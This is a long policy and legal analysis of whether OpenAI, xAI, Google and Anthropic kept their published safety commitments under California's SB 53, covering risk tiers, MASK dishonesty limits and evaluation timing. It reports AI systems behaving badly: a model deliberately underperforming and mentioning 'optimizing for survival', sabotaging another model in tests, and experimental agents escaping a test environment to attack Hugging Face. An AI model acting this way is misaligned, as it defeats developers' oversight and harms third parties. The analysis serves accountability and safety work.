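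Three of the six examples the paper prints from the dataset apply a law to conduct that came before it. One marks a border-surveillance project that ended in 2020 as complying with the EU AI Act of 2024. Another marks a Dutch bank's delays between 2010 and 2016 as violating a 2024 directive on money laundering, and the quoted passage comes from the directive's introductory explanations. The researchers chose which examples to show, though six are too few to give an error rate for all 106,009 cases.

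The quality test would not catch the problem because it did not check whether the label was legally correct. Three AI models and three doctoral students rated how relevant each rule was to its case, and the students' ratings for SB 53 averaged 92%. The Mixtral entry could still score well, since the finding and the model card both concern safety reporting.

A more capable model might make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to choose between "violates" and "complies", when the right answer for Mixtral is "does not apply". An automated check should therefore first establish whether the passage imposes a duty, whether that duty was in force on the relevant date, and whether it covered this company and model. It should compare the texts only after that, and it should also be able to answer "cannot tell" when the public record doesn't contain the necessary information.

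People using the 65 scores need to know which documents the researchers scored. For Anthropic, they scored the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". The researchers left it out because the older document was more comprehensive. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a California regulator would first need to know which document Anthropic had adopted to satisfy the law.

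Even with the right document and the right rule, a score shows only what a company has written, not how it behaves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful practices and a sparse framework can score below one that makes good promises and ignores them. The Future of Life Institute gets somewhat more information about behavior by surveying companies. For example, OpenAI's answers indicated that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. But the institute could not verify companies' answers and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

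G42 scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits of its compliance with its framework, and it would keep that score even if the audits never happened. To find out whether a company kept such a promise, a checker has to compare the framework with later evidence, as critics of OpenAI have done with its system cards. A published audit report would be better evidence of G42's adherence than its scores on all 65 criteria.

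## OpenAI's framework and system cards under California's SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. In September it said that three later releases had come without the risk tiers set out in a newer OpenAI framework. OpenAI disputes both accusations, and no court has ruled on either.

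In each case, the Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its system cards, which is about all an outsider can do to check whether OpenAI follows the framework. Whether the February accusation holds depends on a condition that OpenAI says was always part of its rule. The September accusation is weak on missing labels but much stronger on loss of control, because neither the Midas Project nor Fortune, which reported the group's analysis, found an assessment of that risk for any of the three models.

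### The "High" rating and its safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models in several areas of severe risk, including cybersecurity. A "High" cyber rating means a model could remove current bottlenecks in large hacking operations, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the company's first model to reach that level. The framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a High model.

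OpenAI was more hesitant in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model warranted a High rating. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company could not rule the rating out. It applied the rating as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards".

The dispute is about what those safeguards include. OpenAI lists four in the card, all of which protect against human attackers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations automatically, acting against accounts that repeatedly misuse the model, and checking the identity of people who often use its riskier functions. The Midas Project says the framework also required safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself works against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research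 or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI gave the model the High rating apparently without these protections in place.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses the episode under the heading "Evading the rules" and highlights OpenAI's sentence about activating the safeguards. That sentence raises the question of whether OpenAI described its safeguards accurately, as well as whether it followed its framework. If the High rating required misalignment safeguards and OpenAI left them out, its statement was at best incomplete.

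OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and concluded that the rule did not apply.

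Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents and said OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its Preparedness Framework that same week, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. Instead, OpenAI said the rule had always meant this, so its defence depends on the original wording. It could argue instead that the system card itself published a change, but it would then have to concede that it had changed the rule.

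In Nolan's account, the framework ties the safeguards to high cyber risk and the autonomy condition comes from the card, which supports the Midas Project's position. But a later article, published in July, described the disputed protections more narrowly, as safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" (Fortune, 2026). Under that wording, wide use inside OpenAI would trigger them, but selling the model to customers would not. A checker would therefore need to know how many OpenAI staff used GPT-5.3-Codex, for what, and when they started.

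### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods

Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, its defence works only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy on "proxy" tests, and that internal experts had confirmed the finding, including its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether risks are acceptable. It has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project responded that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

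The system card contains evidence for both sides. In one set of tests, the model must carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, though a scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. OpenAI wrote that the model made coherent progress over many steps, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But a model can improve and still be below a threshold. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. On OpenAI's own tests of research and engineering work, it did about as well as its predecessor or slightly worse.

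Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also examined a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model outperformed human specialists on tasks that involved secretly damaging another AI model, averaging 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo counted the best of ten attempts, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Because the tasks were short and Apollo had told the model to do the damage, the scores measure skill at sabotage and are little evidence of autonomy or intent. The model rarely deceived anyone on its own initiative, but it sometimes underperformed deliberately, and in some cases it mentioned "optimizing for survival" in its written reasoning.

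Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI made that kind of argument in its February defence, saying that the model did not need the extra safeguards because it could not operate alone for a long time. OpenAI had not shown that the model would behave well if it could.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy differently. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out a High capability, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy on tests that OpenAI itself regards as stand-ins for a proper measurement. SB 53 does not forbid this, and the framework may allow it. Under the cyber standard, however, OpenAI would have had to show that it could rule out long-range autonomy before omitting the misalignment safeguards.

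Internal records could settle most of this. A 2025 memo that included the autonomy condition would strongly support OpenAI, and an employee's pre-launch warning that the required safeguards were missing would count strongly against it. The Safety Advisory Group's notes would show how it reached its judgement about autonomy.

### Which document was legally binding

Everyone in the February dispute treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. OpenAI argued about the framework's wording and did not tell Nolan that critics were citing the wrong document. This is good evidence that the framework had that legal status at the time, but it is not a formal designation. Before seeking a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General would want to establish which document OpenAI had adopted under the act between January and May.

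The later releases are easier to check because OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for its legal duties on 28 May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under the California act. It is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices beyond what the law requires.

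OpenAI could have edited the new document over the summer. The PDF has no date or version number, although OpenAI promises in it to publish material changes within 30 days. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' policy pages, detected an update to the framework's web page on 4 September, just after GPT-6 Astra came out. The update only replaced links to related articles. The service tracks the web page, not the PDF, so it could have missed changes to the framework itself.

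The new framework probably weakened the commitment at issue in February, because it does not specifically promise misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI instead commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels. It applies this process to internal deployment only "in some cases". In July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, some experts asked whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. By then, the promise to implement them may no longer have been enforceable under SB 53. The Attorney General could argue that the new framework incorporates the older one, since OpenAI writes that the two "together describe" its practices. But that wording is weak support for the claim that OpenAI adopted both as legal commitments.

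### Three releases without risk tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for most of them. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. A Tier 2 model does sustained work at about an expert's level and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

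*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's second accusation on 14 September. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of their system cards gave a tier in any category, and the Midas Project alleged at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

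OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations. It did not tell Fortune where to find the missing tiers or a loss-of-control assessment.

| Release | Legal framework on that date | Ratings in the system card | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
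| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | Preparedness Framework, as both sides assumed | High for cyber and biology, below High for AI self-improvement | No rating, but results from Apollo on sabotage and deception |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | Frontier Governance Framework | No tiers | No assessment located |
| GPT-5.6, July | Frontier Governance Framework | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, no tiers | No assessment located |
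| GPT-6 Astra, early September | Frontier Governance Framework | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, including "Critical" for cyber, no tiers | No assessment located |

Whether the missing items amount to a breach depends on several passages in the law and the framework, some of which help OpenAI.

| Provision | What it provides | Effect on the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, adherence | A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish its framework | Makes OpenAI's commitments enforceable without adding to them |
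| SB 53, summaries | The transparency report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments done under the framework, and their results | Requires the result of any loss-of-control assessment, but does not mention tiers |
| Framework, section 2.2 | "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control | Supports the Midas Project, as OpenAI attached no condition |
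| Framework, section 2.2 | OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Supports OpenAI on the missing tiers |
| Framework, section 2.3 | When deciding whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | Suggests that OpenAI considers tiers before a release, though not that it publishes them |
| Framework, section 2.4 | Loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory", except for self-improvement | Supports OpenAI on the tiers, much less on the assessment |
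| Framework, section 4 | OpenAI records its results in a Model Report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report | Supports the Midas Project, because SB 53 requires the company to publish that report |
| Framework, section 4 | OpenAI publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch | Supports OpenAI only if the other reporting exists and is public |

### Missing labels and a missing assessment

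OpenAI's framework is looser than Fortune's description, which says it commits OpenAI to give each new model a tier in all four categories and to apply particular mitigations at each tier. The framework doesn't list mitigations by tier, and OpenAI doesn't expressly promise in it to publish a model's tier. It also doesn't define any tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI had none to assign in that category.

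Another reason manipulation is the weakest part of the accusation is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. The definition covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage through help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful oversight, or a model's escape from control. OpenAI needed the manipulation category for the EU Code, and it says in its framework that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may still have to do what it wrote about manipulation, but SB 53 does not separately require it to summarize that risk.

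The missing cyber tier matters more, but readers can largely infer it. OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, including the phrase "removing existing bottlenecks". Astra's Critical rating, which Fortune explains as the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously, closely resembles Tier 3. If the card contains that rating and the evidence for it, OpenAI has disclosed nearly everything a tier number would have added, and a fine for omitting the number would be hard to justify.

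That reasoning does not extend to loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no such assessment, so readers have no rating to convert into a tier. OpenAI also wrote, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it made no estimates for these three models, it failed to adhere to its framework. If it made the estimates but kept them private, it omitted summaries that SB 53 requires in the transparency report. If it published them outside the system cards, it may have complied, and it could resolve the dispute by saying where they are.

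The phrase "or in other reporting" lets OpenAI choose where to put extra details, but SB 53 requires it to publish the summaries in the transparency report by the time it releases the model. A confidential report to the EU's AI Office would not meet that duty. Outside test results for GPT-6 Astra would not meet it either, because the act requires the developer's own assessments.

OpenAI has better arguments than the one it gave Fortune. Its framework treats self-improvement as one source of loss-of-control risk, and the company rated GPT-5.3-Codex for self-improvement under the Preparedness Framework. It also published Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage. If the later cards contain similar material, a court might accept it as a loss-of-control summary even though it appears under other headings. The summary would probably be partial, because such test scores do not estimate how likely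 or severe a loss of control would be.

OpenAI could also argue that the framework describes its usual practice without promising to follow it for every model. Most of the relevant sentences begin with "we estimate" or "we employ" rather than "we will". But SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and then comply with that description. If descriptive sentences were not binding, the duty to comply would cover very little. The word "exploratory" does little to excuse the missing assessment, because it implies that OpenAI may redraw the tiers, not that it may skip the analysis.

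One of the models might fall below SB 53's threshold for training compute, which would be an objection to the whole accusation. OpenAI did not raise this in its replies to Fortune, but an investigator should still confirm each model's training compute.

### Enforcement, good faith and redactions

The Midas Project can publish its analysis or send it to the Attorney General, but only the Attorney General can sue. Penalties depend on severity, and the act caps them at $1 million per violation. One violation for each of the three releases could therefore cost OpenAI up to $3 million. It is unclear whether each missing assessment would count as a separate violation.

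The Attorney General cannot issue rules to clarify the act's definitions, though earlier drafts would have allowed it. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the Legislature, as FPF's *California's SB 53* explains. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits, according to Lawfare. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill.

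Before the act took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Both accusations against OpenAI fit this description, since they came from a nonprofit and reached the public through a magazine.

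The act's good-faith defence protects only statements. It could cover OpenAI's claim that it was activating the associated safeguards, or its public assurances that it complies with SB 53, but not a failure to follow the framework. If a court decided that the Preparedness Framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not excuse the breach, though it might reduce the penalty.

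A company that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction. OpenAI did something close to this in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, where it said that its account of the cyber safeguards was a public summary of an internal report and left out details that could help attackers. Readers therefore know that a fuller document exists, so an investigator would know what to request.

If OpenAI withheld a loss-of-control assessment because publishing it would be dangerous, it should have explained the omission in general terms, unless even that would have been unsafe. The Attorney General could then demand the unredacted original, which the act requires the company to keep. If no original exists, OpenAI can't rely on the redaction rule.

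### What the Attorney General has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta has not publicly endorsed either of the Midas Project's accusations. In February his office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. His actions since then have mainly concerned the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

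Around the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the intrusion and broader monitoring of whether the AI industry complies with state law. That monitoring could cover missing risk assessments, but the office did not name any.

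California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

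There are plausible reasons for that choice. SB 53 did not cover the intrusion, according to the title of *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 also provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a court order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

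Bonta's complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The Midas Project made a similar allegation in February, but that one concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, while Bonta's concerns the testing of experimental models. A ruling for Bonta would not show that the Midas Project had read the Preparedness Framework correctly.

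The complaint also describes how hard it can be to get a company's records. According to Bonta, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. He says it did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a statement in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem at every major lab.

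These are allegations at the start of a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have legitimate objections to some of the demands. But the same kind of dispute could delay an SB 53 investigation. To check the missing loss-of-control assessments, Bonta's office would need OpenAI's internal risk analyses for three named models. That request is narrower than one for every incident across the company's research, so OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss as too broad.

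### Carnegie's advice and the governor's proposals

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, came out six days before the lawsuit. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to settle on detailed rules.

The report identifies several decisions California must make early, including which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework, and how to sort incoming incident reports. It recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. It describes SB 53 as a first step that later laws should build on.

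If California accepts "where appropriate and practicable" as enough detail about when OpenAI uses risk tiers, nobody outside the company can say that it should have used one. The state could ask OpenAI to name the circumstances in which it will not assign a tier, and to record its reasons when it doesn't. That would let OpenAI keep its flexibility and give investigators a recorded decision to examine. SB 53 does not clearly give anyone the power to require this, although the Attorney General could argue that a framework too vague to follow fails to describe the company's approach.

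Three of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves. They are a reason to read its advice with some care, though the three organisations' interests do not all align.

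Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom's administration proposed going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

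These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law requires OpenAI to explain the missing assessments. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether the company had made them. If a state standard required a loss-of-control assessment before every release, no one would need to argue about what OpenAI meant by "we estimate".

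## Commitments by xAI, Google and Anthropic checked against what they released

The Midas Project has made similar complaints about three of OpenAI's competitors. It says that xAI ignored its own numerical limit on lying, that Google upgraded a model without publishing the new evaluations its framework called for, and that Anthropic kept its strongest promises out of the document that California can enforce, then dropped one of them. The companies' own documents support most of these claims but correct some details. They also show a gap in xAI's later testing that may matter more legally than the episode the group highlighted.

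### xAI's limit on lying

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an update within three months, but the update took six. Under the updated version, dated 20 August, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025).

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built each question in *The MASK Benchmark* around a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The tester first sends a "pressure prompt", which might ask for a press statement that would read better if the rate were lower. The tester also asks about the rate neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no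 matter. Another AI model then extracts the claim from each answer. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the tested model's belief, and a pressured answer that contradicts them counts as a lie.

Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the neutral answers conflict. A model that lies on 49% of the questions therefore isn't necessarily honest on the other 51%, and a developer could lower the lying rate by training its model to give evasive answers.

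The 50% limit was not demanding. Of the ten models whose lying rates Ren and colleagues listed in March 2025, eight were already below it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 26.6%, and xAI's Grok 2 had the highest, at 63%.

MASK was also an odd choice of test for loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". Some of the prompts ask a model to write material that would mislead other people, so a high score may partly reflect obedience to the user. That is a fair criticism of the limit, but it doesn't excuse xAI's failure to meet the limit, since xAI chose the test.

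### The coding model that scored 71.9%

Six days after setting the limit, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", because it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The company didn't mention the limit in the card, so it neither claimed an exemption nor admitted that the model had exceeded the limit. The Midas Project nevertheless describes xAI's explanation as a claim that the limit didn't apply.

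The August framework has no exemption for coding models. It does say that the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" may outweigh the risks a benchmark has identified. xAI could have relied on that passage, but it would have needed to weigh the benefits against the risks, and it did not do so in the card. The framework's example is also much narrower, describing a model with dangerous hacking skills being given to trusted parties who would use it mainly for defence.

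xAI's explanation also fits badly with another passage in the card, where xAI says the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model" and gives this as its reason for running most of the same tests as for Grok 4. The Midas Project adds that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on its own than with one that only chats. That seems right, but MASK is weak evidence about how a coding agent behaves, because xAI ran it without the software that lets the model edit files and run programs.

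Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the violation in the week Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The act was not yet in force, so xAI had broken a public promise but not the law. Another xAI model was probably over the limit too. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, lists rates for Grok 4 Fast of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. xAI could not have defended the 63% by saying Grok 4 Fast was only for coding.

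### Whether 49% is below 50%

xAI released two versions of Grok 4.1 in November 2025, one called Thinking that reasons before it answers and one that responds directly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate on MASK of 0.49 for Thinking and 0.46 for the other version. The Midas Project mistakenly calls the first figure an "honesty rate", which would mean a lying rate of 51%, just over the limit.

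On a plain reading, then, Grok 4.1 Thinking passed. But MASK is a sample of the situations in which a model might lie, and a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score. xAI says the dataset has 1,000 questions. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance variation, is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 52%. If the model's true rate were exactly 50%, a test of this size would produce 490 or fewer lies about 27% of the time, so the result can't be used to distinguish a model just under the limit from one just over it. Distinguishing 49% from 50% with 95% confidence would take about 9,600 questions.

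Grading errors add to the uncertainty. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated result 86.4% of the time. The mismatches may largely cancel out, but even a small imbalance could matter. If the grader wrongly cleared 7.3% of answers and wrongly flagged 6.3%, the true rate would be one percentage point higher than the reported one.

xAI still met its limit, which applied to the score on MASK, because that score was below half. But meeting the limit gave little assurance that the model would lie less than half the time in similar situations. xAI could have allowed for sampling error by requiring a score below about 47%, which the Thinking version did not achieve.

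xAI also wrote in the card that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies". Yet both versions lied more often than Grok 4, which scored 0.43. The company may have meant that Grok 4.1 lied even more before the training, but it gave no earlier figure, so nobody outside can check.

### How the limit disappeared

At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) published a new framework to comply with SB 53. It kept the MASK limit and the let-out clause, so California's Attorney General could now enforce what had been a voluntary promise, at least for models the act covers.

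The next result, a dishonesty rate of 27% in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), looks much better and is too far below half for sampling error to matter. However, xAI used a "modified version" of MASK and did not explain the changes. It compared the 27% with a score of 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it had published for the original test, so some of the improvement may come from the changes to the test.

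xAI also did not report a MASK score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, because the test's system prompts interfere with the agents' instructions. That is a sensible technical reason, but the framework made a score below 50% a condition of deployment and had no exception for modes that are hard to test.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Limit then in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Below 50%, voluntary |
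| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Below 50%, voluntary |
| Grok 4.1 without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Below 50%, voluntary |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, modified test | Below 50%, under SB 53 |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | April 2026 | Not reported | Below 50%, under SB 53 |

If SB 53 covers Grok 4.20, the last row raises a more serious legal question than the 71.9%. xAI would probably answer that one score is enough because both modes run the same model, but the modes behaved somewhat differently on other tests. For example, the error in the model's stated confidence was 0.19 with one agent and 0.26 with several. An investigator would need to know whether xAI tried to adapt the test and who decided to release the mode without a score.

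In June 2026 xAI replaced the framework with one that doesn't mention MASK or set any numerical limits (xAI, 2026), so the question won't arise again. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", a phrase that also appears in OpenAI's framework, but it doesn't define any tiers. It also doesn't explain in the document why it removed the limits. A checker would want to find out whether xAI published elsewhere the justification that SB 53 requires.

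xAI also dropped its limit of 1 in 20 on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions. In the Grok 4.1 card, it reported that its filter missed 3% of direct biology requests but 20% of those that used prompt injection, a technique for slipping instructions past safeguards. The company never specified whether the limit applied to such disguised requests. The model might also still refuse requests that the filter missed, so the miss rates aren't answer rates.

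xAI may have had good reasons to stop relying on MASK. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", and the changelog in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records a correction to the MASK results five days after publication. Both suggest that the company had trouble with the test or with its own use of it. It could have announced a replacement limit on a better test.

### Google's Deep Think update

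In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind said it would conduct a further risk assessment if a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It didn't define "material" or give a numerical threshold. It also allowed itself to skip steps where an earlier assessment was still appropriate, and it didn't commit in this passage to publishing the new assessment.

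On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a setting that makes Gemini spend more computation on hard problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google released no new safety results with the upgrade.

When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". According to the blogger thezvi's post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that the framework did not require new tests but that Google had run some anyway and would share them.

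A week after upgrading Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to thezvi, the new Deep Think was a way of running that model. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, instead calls Deep Think the technical foundation of 3.1 Pro. On either account, subscribers had been using a new model for a week while Google cited tests of the old one.

The scores fit this explanation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the new model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in its ordinary reasoning mode. If Deep Think was running on that model, the better model accounts for about 46 of the 53.5 points gained, and Deep Think's extra computation accounts for the rest.

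Google published the safety results with the new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", which found that the model had not reached any of Google's "critical capability levels", the company's name for its thresholds. But performance had risen in areas the framework covers. The average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 relative to a human baseline, and the model succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had consistently solved. It seems unlikely that Google could have known the old assessment was still appropriate without running new tests.

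Google may well have run the tests in time, but the card gives the results "as of February, 2026" with no test dates, so readers can't tell whether it finished before 12 February. If it did, it kept its promise and published late. Otherwise, it released the model to subscribers before completing the assessment. A dated test log would show which happened.

Publishing late could itself breach SB 53, which was in force by then. If the law covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and the public first got the model through Deep Think, the transparency report was due on 12 February. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, complained at the time that companies that disclose nothing escape the scrutiny others get for disclosing risks.

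Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on different grounds. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computation could already get similar performance by building their own system around existing models. He said developers should therefore test each model as it would perform with, say, $1,000 of computation per problem, after which a setting like Deep Think would need little extra testing. thezvi replied that this argument holds only if Google's system is no better than what outsiders could build, and that making such performance cheap and easy to use itself changes the risk.

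Brown's proposal is good for upgrades that only add computation. Google's cyber results partly support it, because Deep Think showed no more hacking ability than the ordinary mode, even with a lot of computation. But the proposal doesn't help Google much here, because the underlying model also seems to have changed.

### Anthropic's two documents

xAI and Google each had a commitment that someone could compare with a release. With Anthropic, the main dispute is about which commitments the law can reach. Before SB 53 took effect, the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act, and it kept the older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

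| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Anthropic's framework under SB 53 |
| Risks | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control |
| Safeguards | Detailed commitments, originally in the form "if a model can do X, we will apply Y" | Capability tiers and a general approach to safeguards, with none binding at a given tier, according to the Midas Project |
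| Pausing | A core commitment until version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026 | No binding pause, on the Midas Project's reading |
| Cost of breaking it | Mainly reputation | Civil penalties |

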